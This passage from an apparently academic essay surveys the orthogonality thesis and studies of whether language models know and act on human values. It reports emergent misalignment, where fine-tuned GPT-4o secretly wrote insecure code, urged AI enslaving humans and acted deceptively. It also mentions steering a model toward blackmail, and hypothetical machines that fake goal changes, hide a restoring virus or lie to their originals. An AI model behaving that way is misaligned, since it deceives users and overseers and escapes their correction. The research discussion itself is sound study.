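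Being easy to read can put an agent at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if he is unsure. If he can see that the machine is unable to lie, it will tell him whenever the castle is strong, so he can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, this machine loses 5 on average. The attacker won't believe a machine that can lie, so he raids the fields every time and that machine loses only 2.

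Miller and colleagues state three conditions that account for most cases in which an agent would want to change its goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. A machine that can overpower everyone does not meet the second condition.

The third condition is demanding because goals are hard to read. Rivals may not need to know a goal exactly, but *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even to find a reward function that would lead to nearly the same strategic behaviour. Miller and colleagues suggest that machines might show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. But a machine would serve its old goals even better by only pretending to change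 them, and it might hide a virus that later restored them. Other machines would expect such tricks and demand evidence that is hard to fake, which makes changing goals less worthwhile. Reputation may also be an easier way to earn trust, though Miller and colleagues think it fails when an agent can gain enough by cheating once.

They expect the largest changes where many evenly matched machines compete for scarce resources and slightly less successful ones die. Each machine would gain by giving more weight to influencing the others, for example by being a reliable ally, and the survivors might end up with almost the same goals. A machine that started as a paperclip maximizer would probably still give a little weight to paperclips. The machines could avoid this if they agreed to limit the changes and could enforce the agreement.

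Miller and colleagues offer these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment, more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. They do not dispute a weak form, which holds only that more or less any such combination is possible in some environment. The Alignment Forum uses the same two labels for a different distinction. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine with no rivals could keep wanting only paperclips. Even a machine that starts to care about thumbtacks does so at first because it expects the change to lead to more paperclips, without anyone having to show it what is good about thumbtacks.

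## Do language models understand human values they may not hold?

An agent can understand another's goals and still give them no weight. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* warns that a superintelligence might treat human values this way. Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought a machine too confused to tell human happiness from a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know the difference, but argued that it would choose its actions by criteria its programmers had given it earlier, when neither they nor it understood human values well. If those criteria were slightly wrong, the machine might later work out exactly what the programmers had meant and have no reason to do it.

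People treat natural selection in much the same way. They can learn that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and still use contraception. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this example in a 2017 research agenda, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI concluded that a machine able to work out its designers' intentions will pursue them only if somebody builds it to do so.

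When Bensinger wrote, no program could discuss human values sensibly. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, now can.

### The burning building

In a story by Yudkowsky, a man wishes that his mother were farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The man wanted her alive and unhurt, but he specified only distance.

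Barnett thinks that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, counts against the pessimism in such stories. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced machines to be ignorant of human values. But he thinks it expected great difficulty in specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, for a machine to maximise. GPT-4 seemed to him close to providing such a function. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good, and its answers are nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. A machine might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgements openly. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

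Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their warnings were about whether a machine would care about human values, not whether it would know them. The story of the burning building was about how complicated a goal one would have to get a machine to want. Soares added that good answers to everyday dilemmas don't add up to a goal that one could safely give a superintelligence. Such a machine would search among outcomes that nobody has had to judge before, and it might find one that people would approve of at first and later regret.

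Barnett's quotations do show that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 made this look easier, at least for ordinary cases. But Bensinger's warning still applies, because a model that can identify good outcomes on request has shown predictive understanding without necessarily being motivated to bring those outcomes about.

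### Matching people's judgements

Language models predict moral judgements well. One study found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and GPT-3.5's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports this result but disputes that models can stand in for human participants. A correlation can be high even when the ratings differ, because it measures only whether they rise and fall together.

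Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared verdicts and reasons. They gave 500 short moral questions to seven models and to human annotators, three per question. Each question asked whether an act was wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable, or whether someone had shown a particular virtue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority 88% or 89% of the time.

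When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose reasons from a list of ten, such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise. If one person chose harm and disrespect and another chose harm and dishonesty, their overlap was about 0.33, because they shared one of the three reasons chosen between them. On average, people overlapped with one another by 0.42 and with the models by 0.35. The three strongest models overlapped with one another by 0.69.

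Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement about verdicts can hide disagreement about reasons. The evidence supports them, but the gap is modest, since people often disagreed with each other about reasons and the figure for the models includes some small models. The similarity among the leading models is more striking. They seem to have learned one typical way of justifying a verdict, while people have many.

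*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a clearer failure of prediction. Two groups of people, of 125 and 742, read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated his moral character and likely motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher then gave the story to five language models and told each to answer as people of various ages and backgrounds.

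The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's character but not the motives people saw in him. In the smaller human group, reporting the fraud barely changed how much readers thought he wanted to help others, but it raised the models' ratings of this motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated a reporting physician 0.66 points higher than a silent one on wanting to harm a colleague, while the models' ratings changed little or inconsistently. Although one small model's character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, it made the important mistake of rating a physician who went to the press no better than one who said nothing.

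Like an overly charitable interpreter, these models predicted that people would see a good act as well-meant, but people were more suspicious. Wu and Dreher cannot say whether the cause is the training text, later training or how the models use rating scales.

Both studies concern models' predictive understanding, which is good for verdicts but less consistent for the reasons behind them. The results also weaken McDowell's argument if it implies that a system without human concerns could not learn to apply words such as "cruel". They don't establish appreciation, because a model could learn which reasons people give without seeing their force. They also don't show whether knowing about values can be separated from being motivated by them, because the models only had to answer questions.

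### Speaking for other people's values

A model can also answer on behalf of values that its developers did not train it to favour. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), researchers instructed models to hold a particular moral value and then placed their answers on a political map. Models told to value care or fairness moved toward the libertarian left, and those told to value authority or purity moved toward the authoritarian right. Social psychologists have found the same associations in people. The size of the shift varied with the value and the wording of the instruction, so the models had learned the direction of the human pattern better than its strength. The Americans whom Graham and colleagues studied similarly knew which side cared more about which values but misjudged by how much.

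Language models show predictive understanding of several value systems at once, which makes their own values harder to identify. Someone who can give both a conservative's answers and a liberal's usually has a view of her own to return to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models' views shifted considerably with the conversation. The researchers asked about the same political issues using each side's preferred terms, or starting from each side's assumptions. On a five-point scale, the terms moved the models' answers by 0.74 points on average and the assumptions by 1.14. Changing only the terms made the openly available models switch sides in 17% of comparisons, and the three closed models in 4%. When users described themselves, their stated ideology affected the answers more than their race, gender, age or education.

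A model's knowledge of other people's values therefore influences the stance it expresses to some extent, because the model infers what the user probably thinks and shifts toward it. This stance resembles the goals that Nguyen's players adopt for an evening, except that the players have lasting values to return to. It is less clear what a model returns to, though the closed models switched less often, which suggests that training can make a stance more stable.

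### What models say they value and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with the decisions they make in detailed situations. Choices are better evidence for the genie problem than answers to moral questions, because they help show whether a value affects what the model does.

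In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries, 11 social topics and 56 values. For each combination, they obtained two short descriptions of actions, one by somebody who holds the value and one by somebody who rejects it. For example, a person who values social power decides which doctor the family will see and makes sure everyone obeys. Seven models first rated how much they agreed with each value in each setting, then separately chose between the two actions. On health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power but chose the action that expresses it.

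Shen and colleagues used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how consistently models' choices matched their statements about values. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 lowest, at 0.18. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in only 15% of the 7,392 cases. Its score is much lower than 0.85 because F1 leaves out every case in which the model both endorsed a value and chose the action that fits it. Its statements and choices matched less reliably for values it rejected.

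More thought does not necessarily bring the two closer. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 dilemmas in which somebody asks for advice. A model first stated which of ten broad values, such as benevolence, security or achievement, the advice should encourage. It then wrote its advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A second model judged which values the advice encouraged. The main comparison used 500 of the dilemmas and four models:

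| Model | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and concern for everyone's welfare more often carried over into the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that developers' later training may discourage models from endorsing self-interested values that they can still recognise. If so, training changed the models' motivation without changing their knowledge of these values.

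However, the low scores may exaggerate the conflict. When advice did not mention a value, Rakshit and colleagues counted the advice as neutral toward it. By this measure, a kind friend who gave practical advice about a lease without encouraging benevolence would seem not to act on her values.

A model may also misreport what its choices depend on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between, for example, two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a model's choices. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, and that drug A is one level better on efficacy while drug B is one level better on safety. Then

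score for A = (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) = 1

which corresponds to a 73% chance that the model picks A, mainly because of efficacy.

On new problems, these estimates predicted 80% of the models' choices. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the estimates only 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates. The models' reports were not random, since they rarely named an attribute that the researchers had made irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The models behaved as if they had fairly stable priorities, but their predictive understanding of themselves was incomplete, and an outsider using statistics could sometimes identify those priorities better than the models could report them.

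A model can also fail to act on information it has when nobody suspects it of having other goals. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge studied models moving around simple grids described in text. They estimated what a model believed from its reports and internal activity, and found that it often had the information it needed more reliably than it acted on it. They say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. A wrong move could come from poor use of knowledge rather than indifference to the goal, and the same may be true when a model's advice doesn't match its stated values.

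### Insecure code

The studies so far compared a model's knowledge with its behavior, leaving the model as its developers had made it. Researchers can also change a model's behavior and see whether its knowledge changes too. Developers often change behavior by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In response to prompts unrelated to code, the model then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Nature* published a later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), by Betley, Warncke and colleagues. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers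 to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

In a variation on the experiment, the examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on computer security, and the broad misconduct did not appear. The model wrote flawed code in both cases, so the flaws can't explain the difference. Apparently the model responded to what the examples implied about the writer's purpose. To do this it had to distinguish harming a user from teaching a student, which is a form of predictive understanding, and the distinction affected how it behaved afterward. In this respect its knowledge and motivation were linked, although the result was worse behaviour. According to Nature Asia, nobody yet knows how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

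*Emergent Alignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can make a model such as GPT-4o behave badly without making it forget what is wrong with enslaving people. Its method has a misaligned model assess itself against a general ethical standard, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do, and uses that assessment to help fine-tune the model. The researchers tried this on copies of a model saved at various stages of becoming misaligned, and it restored good conduct in every copy. They conclude that the model could still tell right from wrong. This supports Bensinger's view that such knowledge can remain in place while something else governs conduct. But the further training may also have taught the model right from wrong, so an ethics exam given to the misaligned model before any repair would provide stronger evidence.

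Later work also questions how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both very large. The models usually mastered the narrow task before the misconduct appeared, so stopping training early prevented most of it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to trivial features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

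An agent doesn't seem to have reason to preserve a goal that appears and disappears so easily. The misconduct may be more a way of responding than a terminal goal. The original model also affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well its answers to particular questions would score afterward. The narrow training therefore seems to draw on tendencies already in the model, presumably including what it had learned about how bad people talk.

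### Character traits inside a model

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The activity at one point in a model is a long list of numbers. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) when the model answered honestly and (1, 1) when it answered dishonestly. The difference, (2, 0), would be a direction for honesty. In a procedure called steering, researchers can add some of this direction to the model's activity while it answers and see whether the answers become more honest.

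The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found work similarly, and strengthening the pattern for desperation made a model more likely to blackmail. Steering a model this way can therefore test whether its representation of a trait influences its own conduct or only helps it describe other people.

One experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) combines this method with fine-tuning. The researchers first found a direction for honesty in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial material, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Finally, they used the original model's honesty direction to steer the misaligned model, testing two versions of steering. The more successful version reduced the rate of misaligned answers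 to 21%. The two versions raised the honesty score to 75% and 79%, above the original model's 56%.

The old direction still worked, so the fine-tuned model had apparently kept its internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers while its conduct got worse. To that extent, its motivation changed without a matching change in its knowledge. But strengthening the direction also improved the model's conduct, so the representation was connected to what the model did and wasn't only used to describe honesty in others. Half of the misconduct remained after the model had become more honest than it was originally, which means the fine-tuning had affected more than honesty.

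Tagade and Zhou (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think that emergent misalignment occurs when the model's ordinary character breaks down, whereas some other researchers explain it as the activation of a bad character. Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment made three models give inconsistent accounts of who they were and reduced their performance on self-recognition tests to about chance. Training the models in self-recognition reduced the misaligned behavior and also helped prevent it, while training them on harmless tasks prevented it less reliably. If Tagade and Zhou are right, the misaligned GPT-4o wrote about enslaving humanity because it had lost some of the stability that normally kept it from writing such things, not because it had come to see the appeal of the idea.

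None of these experiments shows whether a model feels anything. A direction labelled "honesty" or "desperation" can change what a model writes whether or not any experience accompanies it, and the same is true of the patterns resembling mirror neurons in much smaller networks. Behavioural tests are even weaker evidence, because models' training text already contains what people say when they are moved, ashamed or in pain. It is therefore unknown whether models have an experiential understanding of human values. Their appreciation of those values is nearly as hard to test, because people usually show that they appreciate a value by defending it in their own words, and models can do that for almost any value.

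### Keys and chests

Researchers trained an agent much simpler than a language model to open chests with keys. It learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous often cite such cases, because an agent that has learned slightly the wrong goal can do well in training and badly elsewhere.

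Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the lesson carries over. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o about this strategy, it rejected it because the game rewards players for opening chests, and he describes GPT-4o as far from the best model. He also told it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and its reasons included saving lives and avoiding unnecessary harm.

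The answer about the keys shows only predictive understanding. An agent that wanted keys for their own sake could agree that its designers had wanted it to open chests, and still go on collecting keys. The answer about cancer is better evidence for Thorstad, because the model, in line with its moral knowledge, refused a means to the only goal he had given it. But the answer was a statement about what the model would do, and the studies of stated and enacted values show that such statements are an imperfect guide to choices.

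Yudkowsky and Soares would not be reassured even by consistently good behaviour. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, accepts that current systems often behave humanely but argues that this reveals little about what they would do with far more power and options. For example, a machine might share every human value except the love of novelty, and choose a future in which the same best day repeats forever. Its behaviour in an ordinary conversation need not reveal that this value was missing.

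Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that a capable model's goals are likely to be wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. He says that no known case of a wrongly learned goal comes close to that, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. The insecure-code experiments partly answer his second point, since they changed the behavior of large language models that could explain, at least beforehand, why the new behavior was bad. They don't answer the first, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about four out of five of the unrelated questions, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it was pursuing a lasting goal when it failed on the others.

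## What follows for the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently?

Today's language models are only one kind of mind, and the orthogonality thesis is about every kind that could exist. Someone who thinks, as Pearce did, that understanding changes what an agent wants can argue against the thesis like this:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent fully understands every value.
2. Whoever fully understands a value is moved by it.
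3. So sufficiently intelligent agents are all moved by the same values, and their goals converge.

If "understands" means predictive understanding, premise 1 is plausible for a superintelligence, but premise 2 is false. Walter can predict everything Ines will do about her piano without wanting to play it, and people with psychopathic traits can work out what others feel and still have little desire to help them.

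Premise 2 is more plausible for experiential understanding, because severe pain may well motivate whoever feels it. But premise 1 would then require a superintelligence to have every feeling that any creature could have, and nobody has shown that predicting a feeling requires having it. Even if part of the agent did feel terror, that part would not have to influence the agent's plans.

Appreciation makes premise 2 even stronger, at least if McDowell is right that nobody fully sees what kindness requires without being moved. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at prediction and planning, and it is unclear why that would make an agent see music or friendship as worth having. If full understanding includes being moved, premise 2 is true by definition, and premise 1 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

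The argument therefore seems convincing only if "understands" means prediction in premise 1 and something richer in premise 2. The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. A superintelligence moved by every value would be moved by an imaginary creature's love of paperclips too. And two agents could be moved by the same things but weigh them so differently that they fought each other.

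### An agent for every goal

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, no amount of knowledge about suffering would make an indifferent agent want to prevent it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that judging cruelty to be wrong always produces some motivation to avoid it. An agent that made this judgement could still want paperclips strongly enough to override that motivation. It might also be possible to build a powerful planner with nothing like human beliefs or desires, which would therefore have no moral beliefs that could move it.

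An agent with an overriding desire to make paperclips would not be a pure paperclip maximizer, since its moral judgements would still have a little influence on what it did. It would presumably spare people whenever doing so didn't reduce the number of paperclips it could make. But people are made of useful atoms and live on land that could hold factories, so sparing them would usually mean fewer paperclips.

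Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, so he first excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be stupid, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, the idealised agent that Millidge contrasted with his learner. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, so it would pursue any goal if someone could measure progress toward that goal and use the measurement as the reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because it would need impossible computing resources. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an agent like it to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. If this designer would succeed, an AI with that goal is possible.

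Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that the designer would fail for some goal. Armstrong argues that they must also say that a human society would fail to build an AI with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive, and that no training or evolutionary process could ever produce one. He calls these extraordinarily strong claims. He hasn't refuted them, because someone who believes that no intelligent agent could want only paperclips will expect all of these projects to fail, but that person has to explain why each one would fail.

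AIXI is also a better example of an agent that wants a signal than of one that wants paperclips. The wiki entry *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that agents designed this way can care only about their sensory input, and that it would be hard to make one care about objects in the world.

The entry's main argument does not depend on AIXI. If aliens paid people for paperclips, those people would need to know which plans produced the most paperclips. The answer would not depend on why they wanted to know, so it could also guide an agent that made paperclips without being paid. This agent would not have to be mistaken about the value of human life, since it could choose its plans without considering that value.

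This supports the weak form of the thesis, that such an agent is possible. The strong form is that the agent could also be at least as capable as the paid people. That would be false if, for instance, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they were. Failing to notice this might make it a worse planner than people who knew that paperclips were pointless and wanted the money.

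Some of the paid people would study electromagnetism out of curiosity and later find it useful in a factory. The entry argues that if such curiosity leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer will know this and study electromagnetism for that reason, instead of looking only at paperclips. This is convincing for an agent that can roughly foresee which studies will be useful, but one that can't might do better with some curiosity of its own.

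### What is possible and what is likely

An agent can be possible without being likely. A builder could make a house without a door, but almost every house has one because people want to get in. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that discussions of AI often treat the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal as if it meant that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the orthogonality thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though an early comment may have influenced them.

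The post gives several reasons to expect a relationship between intelligence and goals. Nearly all developers want machines whose goals are compatible with human life, so they will usually try to build them. They may also find it easiest to copy evolved brains, including their motives. And modelling social behaviour well might require a real sense of social responsibility. These reasons are consistent with Armstrong, who says that the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to make a machine good.

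Which agents are likely depends on how people make them. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that reinforcement learning already treats goals and ability as independent, because developers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any kind of reward. Some systems that play video games have learned to score points by going in circles instead of playing the game properly.

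However, a system trained on a reward may not come to want what the reward was for. The agent that opened chests with keys, for example, learned to value the keys as well. Dung also leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A reward that comes too rarely teaches a system very little. A machine that received its first reward only after turning a whole galaxy into paperclips would never learn to do so. Training can therefore probably produce fewer combinations of goals and abilities than are possible in principle.

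### Reflecting on goals

People sometimes decide that a goal is worthless and give it up, and a superintelligence might be expected to do this better. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for fearing AI overlooks this ability. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. An AI would need general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

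Müller and Cannon describe general intelligence as including the ability to step back from a task and consider what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They argue that a dangerous AI would need a similar ability. A program that plays Go is harmless while it thinks only about the board. It becomes dangerous if it realises that it can't win when it is switched off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They see no reason why a machine that could realise this could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

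Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider this idea but might not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He thinks the Go program would similarly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, because "utility" for this program means games won. This inference is hasty, because a machine that knew English would also know what people mean by such words. But Häggström allows that the machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over pain, and would then say that it cares about Go.

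Reflection would change an agent's goal only if the agent had some standard by which another goal was better. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge the switch by the number of paperclips that resulted, and switching would almost always lead to fewer. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligence could not rise above such a narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed terminal goal.

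Müller and Cannon rightly point out that people revise their goals and act on the new ones. But people usually revise one concern in light of another. A gambler who quits for his children's sake already cared about them. A paperclip maximizer has no other concern to start from. Dung suggests that its goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after reflection. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger for a machine with many conflicting goals, which developers may be more likely to build than a pure maximizer.

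Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They think anyone who assumes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis allows for such a machine. As Dung explains, the thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, not that intelligence is independent of skill at moral reasoning, so a paperclip maximizer could write excellent papers on ethics.

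### Should a paperclip maximizer try happiness?

The machine that considered preserving ecosystems had an instrumental reason to keep its goal, as most agents do on Bostrom's account. The wiki entry on orthogonality illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people, he will refuse it because he expects taking it would lead to murders.

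The same reasoning applies to an experience that might change an agent's goals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips, and somebody offers to let it feel happiness. If its goal survives, the experience will help it manage its human workers and raise the total by 5%, to 1,050,000. If the experience makes it care about happiness instead, it will make only 1,000 paperclips. Let *p* be the probability that its goal changes. If it accepts,

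expected paperclips = (1 − *p*) × 1,050,000 + *p* × 1,000 = 1,050,000 − 1,049,000*p*

This is more than 1,000,000 only if *p* is less than 50,000 / 1,049,000, or about 4.8%. The machine should decline if it thinks the chance of change is higher than that.

The calculation leaves out how happy the machine would be afterwards and whether happiness really is better than paperclips. If the machine learned that everyone who feels happiness comes to see its value, it would have an even stronger reason to refuse to feel it. This is a further problem for premise 1 of the argument from understanding, because a superintelligence might be able to gain a full appreciation of happiness but choose not to, for the sake of its paperclips.

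But the machine can protect its goal only from changes it foresees. Suppose it estimates the chance of change at 1% when the real chance is 20%. It expects about 1,039,500 paperclips and accepts the offer, although the true average is about 840,200. If its goal does change, it will have the same kind of reason to keep its new goal, so it won't try to change back.

The machine could reduce this risk. It has much more to lose than to gain, so it should refuse unless it is at least 95.2% sure that its goal will survive. Unlike Paul's candidate for vampirism, it could also let a copy of itself try happiness first. But a copy that came to love happiness might claim that nothing had changed, to get the original to try it too. The machine would therefore have to inspect the copy's goals, which may be difficult even for a superintelligence.

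Because an experience could change an agent's goals in ways it didn't foresee, it is less certain that a paperclip maximizer would remain one. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since a possible maximizer might never have such an experience, or might have it and keep its goal. Intelligent agents would converge on the same goals only if such changes tended to go in the same direction, and an accident that could turn a paperclip maximizer into a lover of happiness might have a counterpart that did the reverse.

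An agent may also deliberately change its goals for reasons other than influencing others who can read them. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, and another that deletes part of its goals because storing that part takes too many resources given how unlikely it is to matter. A paperclip maximizer could, for instance, drop a detailed rule about platinum paperclips if it never expected to find any platinum.

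### If there is a moral truth

Intelligent agents' goals would tend to change in the same direction if the agents kept discovering the same moral truth. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and they can compare moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge. A superintelligence could work out that there is no largest prime number without seeing or touching numbers. So perhaps it could also work out that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and then pursue happiness.

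One weakness of the comparison is that mathematical mistakes often lead to contradictions or to engineering failures such as collapsed bridges, whereas wanting as many paperclips as possible leads to neither. A machine could therefore keep making its beliefs and goals more consistent without ever finding a reason to abandon paperclips.

Häggström points out that the realist needs moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and learning them to compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is correct, he says, most of his argument that a maximizer would keep its goal fails. He is sceptical but leaves the question open.

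Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers' views. Among those who specialise in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. So at most 41% favoured both of these parts of the combination, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer might be neither. The case of the amoralist showed that even the strongest internalism can leave the machine's behaviour unchanged, because an internalist can deny that its moral judgements are sincere.

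The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, offers a different reason for optimism. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically important facts may depend on each other. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity could seriously damage its general intelligence. Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. This defends the possibility of an indifferent superintelligence, but it is less effective against Railton's weaker suggestion about what usually happens when a mind learns. Psychopathy gives Railton only limited support, because many people with strong psychopathic traits do well on tests of understanding others.

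Even if all superintelligent machines discovered and obeyed the moral truth, people might not survive. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, a superintelligence might turn human bodies into matter that produced more of it. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and humanity would keep the Milky Way.

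Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. As agents reflect and their goals change, they might settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they start. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle on almost any goal, whereas the Tall Order allows only one. Under the intermediate possibility, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they would still have to choose the starting point carefully.

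### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical by working out what its goal means. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague, since it leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones that snap at first use. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine must learn the details of its terminal goal. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine needs to leave some paper and some people to use the paperclips, which makes it much less threatening.

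Petersen proposes that a machine can learn its terminal goals by aiming for coherence, which means making its beliefs and its various interpretations of its goals fit together. People seem to do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what a happy life would be for them. The difficulty is that a machine that changes its terminal goal for no reason hasn't learned anything, while one that changes it for a reason must be using some further standard, and meeting that standard looks like its real terminal goal. Petersen replies that coherence is too formal a standard to be a goal itself.

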